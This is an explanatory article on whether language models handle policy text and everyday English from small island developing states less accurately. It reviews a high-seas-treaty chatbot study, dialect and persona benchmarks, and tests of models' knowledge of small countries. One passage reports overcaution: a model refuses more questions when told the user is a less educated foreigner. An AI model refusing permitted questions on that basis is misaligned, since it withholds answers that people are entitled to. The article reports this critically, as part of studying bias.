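# Dialect and writing-style bias in language models: how models handle policy text from small island and developing states

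## The claim about island states' policy writing, and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from very large collections of text and uses them to answer questions, summarise and draft. It shows dialect or writing-style bias when it handles the same content less accurately, or judges it less favourably, if the wording is unlike most of the text it learned from. Most research compares everyday dialects with Standard English, the variety that schools teach and officials write. A narrower question is whether models handle policy documents from small island developing states (SIDS), such as Fiji, Barbados or the Maldives, less well than those from larger and richer countries.

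Ziegler, Lothian and colleagues (2024) suggested that language models might do worse with "policy documents written in different voices by developing countries", particularly those of SIDS. They raised this in one sentence of *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking*, a long paper on chatbots and ocean negotiations. They reasoned that developed countries have produced most of the text on the internet, and that a model best learns the language patterns of the authors who appear most in its training data. They called this speculation and said it needed further research, which nobody appears to have done yet. The sentence appears in the March 2024 preprint; *npj Ocean Sustainability* published the paper in 2025.

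Developed countries probably wrote most of the training text, but outsiders can only infer this because the makers of the best-known models kept their data secret. The imbalance is clear in the scholarly literature on the high seas. *Negotiating the Use of Biodiversity in Marine Areas beyond National Jurisdiction* (2016) examined 59 journal articles by 212 authors. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, accounted for 98% of the authorship, and no author worked in a SIDS. Ziegler and colleagues did not measure whether a model trained mainly on outsiders' prose handles islanders' own prose worse, which is a separate question.

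### The treaty and the chatbot

Their case study concerned the UN agreement on marine biodiversity in areas beyond national jurisdiction, the waters that no country controls, which cover nearly half the planet's surface. The agreement is known as the BBNJ Agreement or High Seas Treaty. Its four parts deal with marine genetic resources and the sharing of their benefits, protected areas, environmental impact assessments, and help for developing countries with skills and technology. Governments adopted the treaty in June 2023 after almost two decades of talks, and it entered into force on 17 January 2026. Membership reached 100 on 23 September, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). Nigeria joined in late November, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN* (2026). The parties will hold their first conference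 from 11 to 22 January 2027.

Colleagues who work with negotiators had asked the researchers whether ChatGPT was safe to use, according to *Leveraging Technological Equity*, a University of Rhode Island profile of co-author Yoshitaka Ota. To find out, the team built a BBNJ Question-Answering Bot in 2023. They loaded it with documents from the fifth and final negotiating session: the finished treaty text, earlier drafts, proposals and statements by delegations, and news bulletins about the talks. Software split the documents into passages of about a paragraph each. An OpenAI model turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages with similar content get similar numbers.

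When a user types a question, the bot converts it into numbers in the same way and ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's. This step is called retrieval. The closest passages, up to about 2,250 words in total, go into a prompt with the question and instructions to act as a helpful policy analyst, answer from the passages, and assume that the question refers to the final draft. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, writes the answer, and the user can open the passages that went into it. An island state's wording could affect both the search and the answer.

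The bot did well on questions about details. It set out the steps of an environmental impact assessment and correctly answered that the treaty covers digital sequence information, meaning genetic data in digital form. Plain ChatGPT, whose training data ended in September 2021, rambled without answering that question. Ziegler and colleagues based their claim of bias on three exchanges in which the bot did worse.

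In one exchange, the researchers asked whether equity is a foundational concept of the treaty. The bot said yes and listed equity among the guiding principles in the preamble. The word appears only once in the treaty, in Article 7, not in the preamble. The researchers suspect that the model repeated language from corporate websites, which often praise equity. Another possible cause is that the bot confused drafts of the treaty, since its collection included several. When they asked for the treaty's definition of cumulative impacts, it gave two options from an earlier stage of the talks.

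When asked about benefit-sharing, the bot replied that the treaty had made it a priority, "particularly for developing countries". Ziegler and colleagues say most negotiators from those countries would dispute this, and they blame the official record for the answer. UN etiquette keeps complaints out of the record, so delegations that disagree write that they "had very rich discussions", and the model's answer repeated this celebratory tone. The researchers then asked what the Pacific SIDS had proposed and got a fuller list, which included funding according to need, simpler applications and technology transfer. This exchange comes nearest to the conjecture, because a good answer depends on using what island states had argued for. The researchers present the second answer as an improvement, but they did not score it against the Pacific submissions.

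The remaining exchange concerned tone. The researchers wrote that the treaty's process for impact assessments "is a failure of the UN to protect developing countries" and asked the bot to explain the shortcomings. It defended the treaty. When they asked a milder question about developing countries' criticisms of the same process, the bot listed the cost, the lack of expertise, and the risk of outside interference in national decisions. But the questions differed in more than tone, since the first asserted a judgement and the second asked for other people's. The researchers acknowledge that the search may also have fetched different passages for each question.

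An error that Ziegler and colleagues put in a different category may be more relevant to how developing countries write. The bot stated that marine genetic resources are the "common heritage of mankind", but the treaty does not describe them that way. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the model did not recognize the phrase as a legal principle and matched it to looser wording about benefits for humanity. A model that reads such a phrase as general goodwill misses the legal claim in it. *Negotiating the Use of Biodiversity in Marine Areas beyond National Jurisdiction* found that, in statements from the 2016 talks, the phrase was more than five times as likely to come from the least developed countries, a UN category that overlaps with SIDS, as from OECD members.

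All this evidence is qualitative, drawn from selected exchanges with one 2023 system running on a model now several generations old. The researchers call their commentary somewhat speculative. They did not measure error rates or compare the bot's handling of a SIDS document with its handling of a similar document from elsewhere, so the study did not test the conjecture. They also tried GPT-4, which made somewhat fewer errors, and reported, without figures, that the biases persisted. Ota has since stated the result more firmly, telling the University of Rhode Island that "we know that this technology is biased". The exchanges give some support to that as a general statement about the bot, but almost none to the specific claim about island states' writing.

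### Who the island states are and what they write

The United Nations' *About Small Island Developing States* lists 39 member states and 18 associate members of UN regional commissions. They lie in the Caribbean, the Pacific, and a third region covering the Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea. About 65 million people live in them, slightly under 1% of the world's population. The UN recognised them as a special case for environment and development in 1992, because their small size, remoteness and exposure to storms and economic shocks leave them few alternatives when something goes wrong.

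The label "small island developing states" (SIDS) covers countries that differ in wealth, geography and language. The United Nations' official list, *Small Island Developing States*, includes wealthy Singapore alongside Haiti, as well as Belize, Guyana and Suriname, which are on the American mainland. *What makes a SIDS a SIDS*, from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), puts the number of qualifying countries between 18 and 58, depending on the criteria. SIDS make up 25 of the 56 members of the Commonwealth, according to the UK government's *UK Small Island Developing States strategy 2026 to 2030* (2026), and many of these govern in English. Cuba and the Dominican Republic write in Spanish, and Cabo Verde writes in Portuguese. A finding about "SIDS documents" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which countries and languages it covers.

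At home, these governments write laws, ministerial replies, climate plans and now the legislation that will carry out the High Seas Treaty. In international talks, they write speeches, proposals for treaty wording and joint declarations. The archive of AOSIS, the Alliance of Small Island States, holds a leaders' declaration on sea-level rise and statehood that opens with a "Recalling" clause like those in UN resolutions, as well as closing remarks to a finance meeting addressed to "colleagues, friends". Island delegates can also be blunt. Island Times' *Palau and Pacific islands push for equity funding* reports that Palau's delegate, speaking for the alliance in talks on the High Seas Treaty, said it was "really unacceptable" for SIDS to have no direct seat on the treaty's scientific body.

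Much of this policy text is written on behalf of groups of states. Palau spoke for an alliance, Trinidad and Tobago spoke for the Caribbean Community, and Fiji gave the closing remarks for the Pacific small island developing states at a treaty meeting in spring 2026. Any distinctive style may therefore come from a bloc and its drafters more than from any one country. How far such texts differ from the English that models handle best is a separate question.

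### Why accuracy matters to small delegations

States are formally equal in UN talks, but their delegations differ in size. Klock and Castro (2022) point out that larger delegations bring more legal and scientific expertise, can attend parallel meetings, and cope better with weeks of late sessions. *Negotiating the Use of Biodiversity in Marine Areas beyond National Jurisdiction* examined the participant lists of 14 meetings held between 2012 and 2016, in the run-up to the High Seas Treaty, and found that 94% of OECD members had attended at least one, compared with 52% of small island developing states (SIDS). It also found that 43% of OECD countries had at least one delegate who attended all of the four most recent UN-level meetings, compared with 8% of SIDS.

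The final text of the treaty emerged in March 2023 after more than 36 hours of closed-door consultations, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026). To make participation more inclusive, the chairs of the spring 2026 session planned no more than two meetings at once, but a one-person delegation still has to miss one when two overlap. Ziegler and colleagues note that officials in governments with small delegations also change posts often and may join a negotiation with little background in its subject. A reliable chatbot would help these officials more than it would help a large foreign ministry, and an unreliable one would probably do them more damage, since they have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake.

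The researchers hoped that chatbots could ease this shortage of staff. A chatbot could teach new officials about the treaty and help an office keep its knowledge of past talks when people leave. It could compare treaty duties with national law, a task that many governments now face with few lawyers. It could also turn a draft into the formal prose of the UN, which is slow work, especially in a second language, or sort through citizens' responses to a public consultation. The researchers expected only marginal gains in equity, because in their view new technology tends to add to the power of those best placed to use it.

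Besides wrong answers, the team fears that officials may trust a fluent reply too readily and lose skills they no longer practise, and that wealthy states may cut their training programmes on the grounds that a chatbot now does the job. It has responded with short courses for negotiators on using ChatGPT with care. Other groups have continued to build tools, including IPOS, an ocean-policy initiative that presented its own language model in April 2025. IPOS used the Seychelles as the real-world case for developing the model, so at least one SIDS government has helped shape such a tool.

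### Dialect, register, style and voice

Ziegler and colleagues wrote of "voices" without defining the word. The research that might bear on their conjecture mostly concerns other kinds of variation, and the four terms below are easily confused. Each row rewrites the same plain sentence, "The fund has not paid the islands yet."

| Term | Meaning | The sentence rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | A form of a language that a region or community shares, with its own regular grammar and vocabulary | "The fund ain't pay the islands yet." |
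| Register | The way language changes with the occasion | "The Conference notes with concern that disbursements from the Fund to small island developing States remain outstanding." |
| Style | A writer's choices where grammar and occasion leave room for choice | "So far the islands have had nothing from the fund." |
| Voice | The recognisable manner of an author or institution: tone, framing, word choice and ways of arguing | "We did not cause this crisis, and we still wait for the money the world promised us." |

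The dialect version could come from several parts of the Caribbean, where the bare verb "pay" after "ain't" is grammatical. It would rarely appear in a government document. Officials in Kingston or Suva write in the legal and diplomatic registers of Standard English, which varies slightly between countries. So evidence that models do worse with a spoken dialect does not show that they do worse with a ministry's submission to the UN.

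Voice raises a different problem, because changing it can also change the content. The first three rewrites keep the original's facts more or less intact, so a researcher could give a model two of them as a parallel pair, two texts with the same meaning and different wording, and attribute any change in the answer to the wording. The last rewrite adds a claim about blame and a promise. Much of what makes a political voice recognisable is content of this kind, so if a model responds to it differently, it may be responding to what the text says.

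### Tokens, training and prediction loss

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, 100 tokens come to roughly 75 words. A common word such as "ocean" is usually a single token, while an uncommon place name may break into several. During training, the model goes through an enormous amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of these steps, the model has learned grammar, facts and habits of phrasing, most thoroughly those that occur most often. Developers then train it further on examples of conversations and instructions to turn it into a chatbot.

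Prediction loss measures how badly the model predicts a given text. For one token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln(p)

Loss is measured in nats. A token to which the model assigns a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. A document's loss is the average over its tokens, and a higher loss means the text is less familiar to the model.

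Suppose a model gives "states" a probability of 0.95 after the words "small island developing". The loss on that token is 0.05 nats. After "big ocean", which High Seas Alliance uses to describe the same countries, the model might give "states" a probability of only 0.10, for a loss of 2.3 nats. (These probabilities are invented for illustration.) Wording that is unusual in the training text raises the loss even when a human reader would find it clear.

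Loss measures how unexpected a text was to a model, not whether the model can answer questions about it. A fisheries report full of local place names may have a high loss and still get an accurate summary. A diplomatic text written in very familiar phrases may have a low loss even though the model misses the complaint behind the polite wording, much as the bot did with benefit-sharing. The conjecture therefore makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that SIDS documents are less predictable to models than comparable documents from elsewhere, and the second is that this lower predictability leads to worse work.

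If a gap does exist, there are three main views of its cause. The first is that unfamiliar English makes a model less accurate, as tests on dialects suggest it can. The second is that models have too little information about small states and would get their affairs wrong however the text was worded. The third is that a model may interpret the text accurately enough, but does harm when it rates, summarises or rewrites the text by the standards of other writers.

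## First view: unfamiliar English makes models less accurate

According to the first view, unfamiliar wording alone makes models less accurate. A model answers a question correctly in the kind of English most common in its training data, but gets the same question wrong in another kind. Researchers have tested this mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. They rewrite each question in another kind of English, give both versions to a model and compare the scores. Scores usually fall for everyday dialects, sometimes by a lot. There is weaker evidence that they fall for Standard English written in an unusual style or by a fluent second-language writer, which is closer to what island governments produce.

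### The same problems in two dialects

Researchers most often compare Standard American English (SAE) with African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with around 33 million speakers. The most careful comparison is *One Language, Many Gaps* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024). To build their benchmark, ReDial, the researchers took 1,216 problems in programming, arithmetic, logic and planning from seven existing benchmarks and hired AAVE speakers to rewrite each one in words that felt natural to them. Speakers with a background in computer science rewrote the programming problems. Other AAVE speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who do not speak the dialect checked that they kept the essential information. The correct answers stayed the same, so the researchers could score the original and rewritten problems in the same way.

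The 11 models tested solved an average of 54.6% of the SAE problems and 47.3% of the AAVE ones. GPT-4o, the best of them, dropped from 83.2% to 71.6%. An instruction to reason step by step cut its loss from almost 12 points to about 4, but raised GPT-4's loss from 7 points to more than 11. Larger models did not reliably lose less accuracy. The large version of Llama 3 lost 6.6 points, while the small version lost only 0.9, too little to rule out chance. The largest proportional drop was on the planning problems, which require working out which steps depend on others and then adding up the times. Average success on these almost halved, from 19.1% to 10.1%.

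One possible explanation is that the models were trained on less AAVE. Lin and colleagues checked this with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model they measured, the SAE problems had a perplexity of 9.4 and the AAVE problems 17.5, so AAVE was less familiar. The researchers then randomly replaced, deleted and added letters in the SAE problems until their perplexity was higher than that of the AAVE versions. If unfamiliarity explained everything, these misspelled problems should have been at least as hard as the AAVE ones. They were easier for two of the three models and harder only for the smallest.

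This complicates the first view but doesn't refute it. The wording changed the scores, but prediction loss did not indicate by how much. Models may correct a misspelled SAE sentence more easily than they interpret an unfamiliar construction, because the misspelled sentence keeps its word order and grammar and their training data contains many typing errors.

### Rewriting into Standard English as a remedy

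If unfamiliar wording causes the lower scores, translating the question into Standard English should fix them. Lin and colleagues tried the simplest version of this, telling models to rephrase each question in Standard English before answering it. Scores on the AAVE problems generally rose, but stayed below the same models' scores on the SAE problems without the instruction. Scores on the SAE problems rose too when the instruction was added, so some of the gain came from restating the problem, which seems to help whatever the dialect. The replies also tended to be longer, and because developers charge by the token, dialect speakers would pay more and still get less accurate answers.

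GPT-4o's mistakes on the arithmetic problems suggest why the remedy falls short. One problem asked how many years two cousins "got between them now". The model rephrased this as a question about how old one cousin was, then solved the wrong problem. In other cases it used irrelevant figures, or set up a formula and never finished the calculation. A model that misreads a dialect will also mistranslate it, and readers are unlikely to notice the error because the translation is in fluent Standard English.

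The experiment covered only one prompt, and the same model did both the translating and the answering. A stronger model or a human translator might do better. But a rewriting mistake matters more in policy text than in a puzzle about ages, because changing "shall" to "should" removes an obligation.

### Dialects that software produces by rule

Hiring dialect speakers is slow and expensive, so other researchers use software. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies the grammatical rules linguists have recorded for each variety. It can turn "She is always studying" into "She always studying" by dropping the verb, or into "She always be studying" by applying all its rules for African American English.

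The researchers took about 35,000 questions from three benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google), SciQ (school science) and MMLU (57 subjects from accounting to religion). They used a program to convert the questions into six varieties, including Indian and Singaporean English, but left the answer options and any supporting passages in SAE. They tested three fairly small models. Singapore is one of the SIDS, so this is one of the few accuracy tests to include an island state's English. However, the program imitates the informal spoken variety, which a Singaporean ministry would not use in a submission to the UN.

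Pan and colleagues report falls in accuracy of up to 20% on a filtered set, which contains only the questions that a model had answered correctly in SAE. They also published results for all the questions that the program had altered, where the falls are much smaller. The table shows the change in percentage points for Singaporean English, the variety with the largest losses on the filtered set.

| Model | BoolQ, all altered questions | BoolQ, only those right in SAE | MMLU, all altered questions | MMLU, only those right in SAE |
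|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | −4.8 | −16.7 | 0.0 | −21.6 |
| Mistral 7B | −5.6 | −11.8 | −2.8 | −10.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.1 | −7.7 | −2.8 | −11.2 |

The filter produces some loss even when the dialect does no harm. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. It reliably gets 120 right and guesses at the other 880, getting a quarter of those, 220, right. Its score is 340 out of 1,000, or 34%. Now suppose someone rewords every question in a way that makes none harder but leads the model to guess afresh. It again gets 120 plus 220 right, so its score is still 34%.

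A researcher who looks only at the 340 questions the model got right the first time will see accuracy fall from 100% to 51%, even though the change had no effect. The model still gets the 120 reliable answers right, but it gets only a quarter of the 220 lucky ones right again, which is 55, for a total of 175 out of 340.

Gemma 2B's results on MMLU show a weaker form of this pattern. It scored 34.1% in both varieties, but more than a fifth of its correct answers became wrong in Singaporean English. It must have gained about as many correct answers on questions it had got wrong before, and the filter discards all of those. GPT-4o-mini is a better model and probably guesses less. Its MMLU score did fall, because it lost about eight correct answers and gained about five for every 100 questions.

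Pan and colleagues prefer the filtered figures because they isolate questions that a model can answer in SAE and fails in dialect. Those figures fairly describe what happens to the person who gets the wrong answer, and a model that changes its answer when a question is harmlessly reworded is faulty in any case. But the unfiltered figures better measure how much worse dialect speakers fare overall. In those figures, the effect of Singaporean English ranges from no change to a loss of 5.6 points, depending on the model and benchmark, and the effect of Indian English ranges from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 4.2.

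The unfiltered figures are also flawed for dialects whose rules apply to few questions. For Chicano English, the program altered only 6,772 of the 11,672 MMLU questions, but the researchers compared the score on those with the SAE score on the whole set. GPT-4o-mini seems to lose 6.1 points in this comparison but only 4.8 on the filtered set. If both comparisons used the same questions, the filtered loss could not be smaller, because the filter leaves out every gain. The problem doesn't affect the Singaporean English figures, since the program altered nearly all the questions.

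#### Three rules behind most of the loss

Pan and colleagues also applied grammatical rules one at a time to find out which ones lowered accuracy. Three stood out: "it" in place of "there", as in "It's a reef near the harbour"; a missing "is" or "are" before a noun, as in "She a minister"; and "y'all" in place of "you". On questions where a rule could apply, and which the model had answered correctly in SAE, each rule alone reproduced at least 45% of the loss that the full dialect caused. In Appalachian, African American and Southern English, the share was 64% to 85%. The researchers conclude that developers could close much of the gap by training models on a few constructions.

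That may be too hopeful, because these results depend on the same filter. If some answers change after any edit, any single rule will reproduce part of the loss. Still, dropping "the" rarely lowered accuracy, while moving a phrase to the front of the sentence lowered it in every model, so some constructions probably cause more trouble than others. The three that caused the most trouble would be out of place in a ministry's submission, although they could appear in a fisher's reply to a public consultation.

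It is hard to say whether dialect text generated by rules overstates or understates the effect on real people. Multi-VALUE applies uncommon rules more often than speakers do, to stress-test models, which should exaggerate the loss in accuracy. But Lin and colleagues found that AAVE written by people lowered scores more than AAVE generated by rules.

#### A test that appears to include the Bahamas

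*Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on far more varieties, including 18 regional dialects and 20 kinds of learner English. One language model rewrote the questions of six benchmarks, following step-by-step instructions for each grammatical feature, and a second checked that the meaning had survived. For the dialects, accuracy fell by an average of 1.3% on knowledge questions and 4.7% on reasoning questions. The falls tended to be larger for dialects whose grammar is further from American English, which fits the first view.

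One of the dialects is labelled BahE, which almost certainly stands for Bahamian English. If so, its results are the most direct evidence available on how models handle everyday English from a small island state. When questions were rewritten in this dialect, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 89.3% to 87.2% on MMLU and from 96.4% to 94.2% on school arithmetic. On WinoGrande, where a model chooses which of two options fills a gap in a sentence, it fell from 85.6% to 73.0%. This larger drop should be treated with caution, because the right answer in WinoGrande often depends on one small grammatical clue that a rewrite can remove. People who reviewed a sample of the rewrites accepted by the checking model judged that about one in six had changed the meaning.

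Lee and colleagues also excluded English-based creoles, the varieties furthest from Standard English. Linguists treat creoles as separate languages, and many people in the Caribbean and the Pacific speak them at home. Accuracy losses on creoles could be much larger than two points, but governments seldom write policy in them.

Similar results outside English suggest that the effect is not limited to American benchmarks. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) reports gaps between standard and regional Vietnamese in all ten models it covers. Models sometimes scored higher on one regional variety than on the standard language, so departing from the standard does not always reduce accuracy.

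### Unusual style within Standard English

Tests of style are more relevant to official documents than tests of dialect. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) report the largest style test in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*. They started with 100 personas, one-to-three-sentence descriptions of imaginary people, and made 12 versions of each by adding a detail about age, education, native language, or gender or sexual identity. A language model then rewrote each passage and question as each of these 1,200 people might have written it. It was told to keep all the information and follow the conventions of correct American English. A separate check removed any passage that no longer contained the answer.

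Ten openly available models then answered three kinds of question. Depending on the model, scores varied across the personas by 27% to 55% on questions about a passage, by 9% to 46% on common-sense questions, and by 43% to 80% on programming tasks. These percentages can make small differences look large. The smallest model solved only about 3% of the programming tasks to begin with, so a few answers changed its score by a large percentage.

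Truong and colleagues also compared the best quarter of personas with the worst quarter and report average differences of 20, 11 and 28 percentage points for the three tasks. These seem to be relative changes, because the scores they list for one model, Qwen3 32B, differ by only 5 points on common sense (78% against 73%) and 6 points on programming (18% against 12%). Even so, solving a third fewer programming tasks because of the writer's style is a real weakness.

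On questions about a passage, largely the same styles were hard for different models. Their scores for the same persona had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On common-sense questions, the correlation was only 0.07. Models were most accurate with academic and technical styles, which had many nouns, complex sentences and an early-university reading level. They were least accurate with styles that had simple sentences, a middle-school reading level and many hedging words such as "maybe". Fourteen personas fell into the bottom quarter on all three tasks for at least six of the ten models. Nine of these personas had not finished high school, and four were elderly.

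Official prose has most of the features that were associated with high scores. A submission to a UN negotiation is full of nouns, technical terms and long sentences, whichever country it comes from. If these results carry over, a ministry's text should be among the easier styles for a model, and the first view implies little or no gap in accuracy between island states' documents and other countries'. Models may be less accurate on citizens' replies to a consultation, which Ziegler and colleagues hoped chatbots could help to sort. A model might misread a plainly written reply from an elderly islander who left school early more often than a lobbyist's reply.

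That inference depends on the personas imitating real writers well, which is doubtful. The text is one language model's imitation of how a person without a high-school education writes, and the researchers say it does not represent any actual group. Vaguer passages are also harder for human readers, even when the answer is still there, and the study did not compare the models with human readers.

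### Second-language writers and users from other countries

Many island officials work in English as a second language, but only one of these studies collected a large set of prompts from real second-language writers. In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) gathered 12,519 prompts from 124 people. In a typical task, participants saw instructions and the answer the model should give, then wrote the text that should lead to it. Most participants rated their own English at the two highest levels of the European scale, roughly the level expected of a diplomat.

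On questions with an objectively correct answer, the differences were tiny. GPT-4o scored 94% with native speakers' prompts and 93% with everyone else's. When the researchers separated out people who had learned English from native speakers in countries such as Britain and the United States, the figures were 95% and 93%. On the one subjective task, guessing a food review's rating, GPT-4o scored higher for non-native writers (84%) than for native ones (77%), often because it read the native writers' reviews as more positive than they were meant to be. The model also did slightly better for non-native writers on tasks where it had to produce text.

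A much larger gap opened when the researchers told the model whether the writer was a native English speaker. Claude 3 Sonnet, instructed to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker, was 88% accurate for native writers and 63% accurate for non-native ones. When the researchers swapped the labels, accuracy was 63% for native writers described as non-native and 87% for non-native writers described as native. The prompts were the same, so the label caused almost the entire gap. Part of the reason was that Sonnet sometimes answered supposed non-native speakers in Spanish, French or Indonesian.

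In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested identity more directly by placing a short biography of the user before each question and leaving the question unchanged. On school science questions, Claude 3 Opus scored 95.6% with no biography, 94.8% when the biography described a highly educated Iranian, 91.7% for an American with little schooling and 69.3% for an Iranian with little schooling. GPT-4's score barely changed, from 96.2% with no biography to 95.4% for the less educated Iranian.

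Some of the loss came from refusals. Across both benchmarks in the study, Claude declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, against 3.6% when it had no biography. In one case, it refused to tell a Russian villager which type of bomb releases a much larger share of its output as heat than conventional bombs do, though it answered "nuclear" when the question came without a biography. Withholding an available answer is a different failure from misunderstanding the question.

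The study has weaknesses as evidence on wording or nationality. Some of the biographies are in broken English, so the user's identity and writing style change together. The small Llama 3 model scored 67.4% on the science questions for one highly educated American but 89% and 90% for two others, so biographical details other than nationality and schooling can change the result. None of the imaginary users came from a small island state. Still, together with the swapped labels, the results show that what a model is told about the user can matter more than the user's English. A policy document usually names the government behind it, so a fair test of wording should keep that name the same in both versions.

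A later test of learner English found much larger falls in accuracy. Across 20 varieties, Lee and colleagues report average falls of 10.9% on knowledge and 22.6% on reasoning, with a maximum of 46.3%. They imitated basic and intermediate learners but left out proficient ones because they considered proficient learners' English close to a native speaker's. Most island diplomats are proficient learners.

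Some of the drop in accuracy may also come from errors introduced when the questions were rewritten. On school arithmetic, the seven models scored between 91% and 96% on the original questions and between 72% and 77% on the basic-level versions. Strong and weak models failed at nearly the same rate, probably because many of the rewritten problems no longer have the original answer. On WinoGrande, every model averaged below 50% at the basic level, which is worse than guessing. The small differences that Reusens and colleagues found with real writers are a better guide to how models handle fluent second-language English.

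### Whether newer models close the gap

Most of these results come from models from 2023 to 2025. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, reran ReDial on eight models, including GPT-5.5, after correcting errors in the benchmark and changing its format to multiple choice. Every model still did worse in AAVE than in SAE, by 1.5 to 5.7 points when it reasoned step by step. GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% in SAE and 88.0% in AAVE. That gap of 3.1 points is smaller than GPT-4o's 4.3 points two years earlier, but the comparison is approximate because the format changed.

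Whether that counts as progress depends on the measure. Scores near 100% leave little room for a large gap in points, so it helps to compare mistakes as well. GPT-4o made about a quarter more mistakes in AAVE than in SAE, and GPT-5.5 made about a third more. Speakers of both varieties now get far better answers than in 2024, but AAVE speakers' relative disadvantage has not clearly shrunk.

Training models to reason at length may help, though the evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, scored slightly higher on MMLU in dialect than in the original, while Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model of the same size, lost two points. But o4-mini, which also reasons at length, lost two points too. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that even a strong model, Claude Opus 4.1, struggled to identify which variety of English a user was writing. This does not amount to a loss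 of accuracy, because a model can understand a sentence without knowing where its author comes from.

Nobody appears to have published a similar accuracy test on the strongest models of late 2026. If the trend in ReDial has continued, they would lose around three points or less on short problems in AAVE, and even less on fluent Standard English. The way people use a model can affect accuracy more than dialect does. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved only 63.3% of the SAE problems and 59.6% of the AAVE ones, so turning reasoning off lowered accuracy far more than switching dialect did.

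## Second view: models lack knowledge of small states, whatever the wording

On the second view, models go wrong because they lack facts about small states. Suppose a coastal plan from Tuvalu's government, written in Standard English, requires each Falekaupule to approve new sea walls. A model that has seen little about Tuvalu may not have learned that a Falekaupule is an island's traditional assembly, and may wrongly write that a ministry approves the walls. Rewriting the sentence in the style of the British civil service would not help, because it would still not explain what a Falekaupule is.

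Models also make such mistakes when they aren't given a document. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, named "Pierreport Hill" as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago instead of El Cerro del Aripo. The question was in plain English, so its wording is an unlikely cause. The researchers picked this example because the model got it wrong, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. Tests that change only the country in a question provide better evidence.

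### The same question about different countries

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models on 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions, for about 200 countries. Error was the difference between the model's figure and the true one, divided by the larger of the two, so an answer of 50 when the truth is 100 has an error of 0.5. The average error was 0.32 for North America and 0.46 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It rose steadily as income fell, from 0.35 for high-income countries to 0.48 for low-income ones.

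Those models date from 2023, but the gap persists in much newer ones. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) varied both the country and the language. Native speakers at a Nigerian university wrote 100 questions in four Nigerian languages about population and health statistics, and translated them into English. The researchers asked eight models the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for three of the five languages.

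| Language of the question | About Nigeria | About the UK | About the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.1 | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 17.5 | 44.9 | 44.2 |
| Yorùbá | 11.2 | 27.5 | 26.6 |

Wording affected models' scores much less than country did in tests with Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole like many islanders' home languages. Models scored about 30 points lower on Nigerian facts than on British or American ones, while asking in Pidgin instead of English lowered scores on Nigerian facts by only 2.6 points. The drop from Pidgin was small partly because the models knew fewer Nigerian facts to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall. On British and American facts, Pidgin lowered scores by 4 to 6 points.

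The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66% and 79% on the British and American questions, but none scored above 31% on the Nigerian questions in any language. Letting models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language changed average accuracy by less than two points, so difficulty in phrasing the answer did not cause the low scores.

The missing knowledge is mainly statistical. Afolabi and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 96% of questions about culture and 98% of those about politics, but only 26% of those about official statistics. The researchers suggest this is because national figures are usually published in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mostly from running prose. If so, a small state could publish all its data openly and models might still learn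 little of it.

Models' local knowledge of other kinds is also patchy. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected over 220,000 questions, largely from school, professional and licensing exams in 86 countries. Four leading commercial models scored, on average, 14.5 points lower on facts found mainly in local sources than on facts about a place that English reference works cover well.

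Law may follow the same pattern. *Place Matters* (2025) found that models invented legal facts more often in New South Wales crime and traffic matters, which mostly fall under state law (a hallucination rate of 0.68), than in family law, which is mostly Australian federal law (0.56). The gap may be due to the kind of law rather than the size of the jurisdiction. The paper predicts even higher rates in small jurisdictions that use less common languages, but does not test this.

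More text about a country does not always mean better recall. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) links factual recall to how often a topic appears, but the models in *NaijaFacts* did about as well on Britain as on the United States, which has far more written about it online. Extra text may stop helping once a country's basic facts have appeared often enough, but Tuvalu is probably far from that point.

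### Small islands compared with their neighbours

Most geographic tests report results by continent. *ListQA* (2026), for example, finds that models do worst on African and Asian topics. Such averages don't show how well models handle Fiji or Barbados. The closest thing to a separate result for island states is the set of country scores that Afolabi and colleagues published for Africa, which has six small island developing states.

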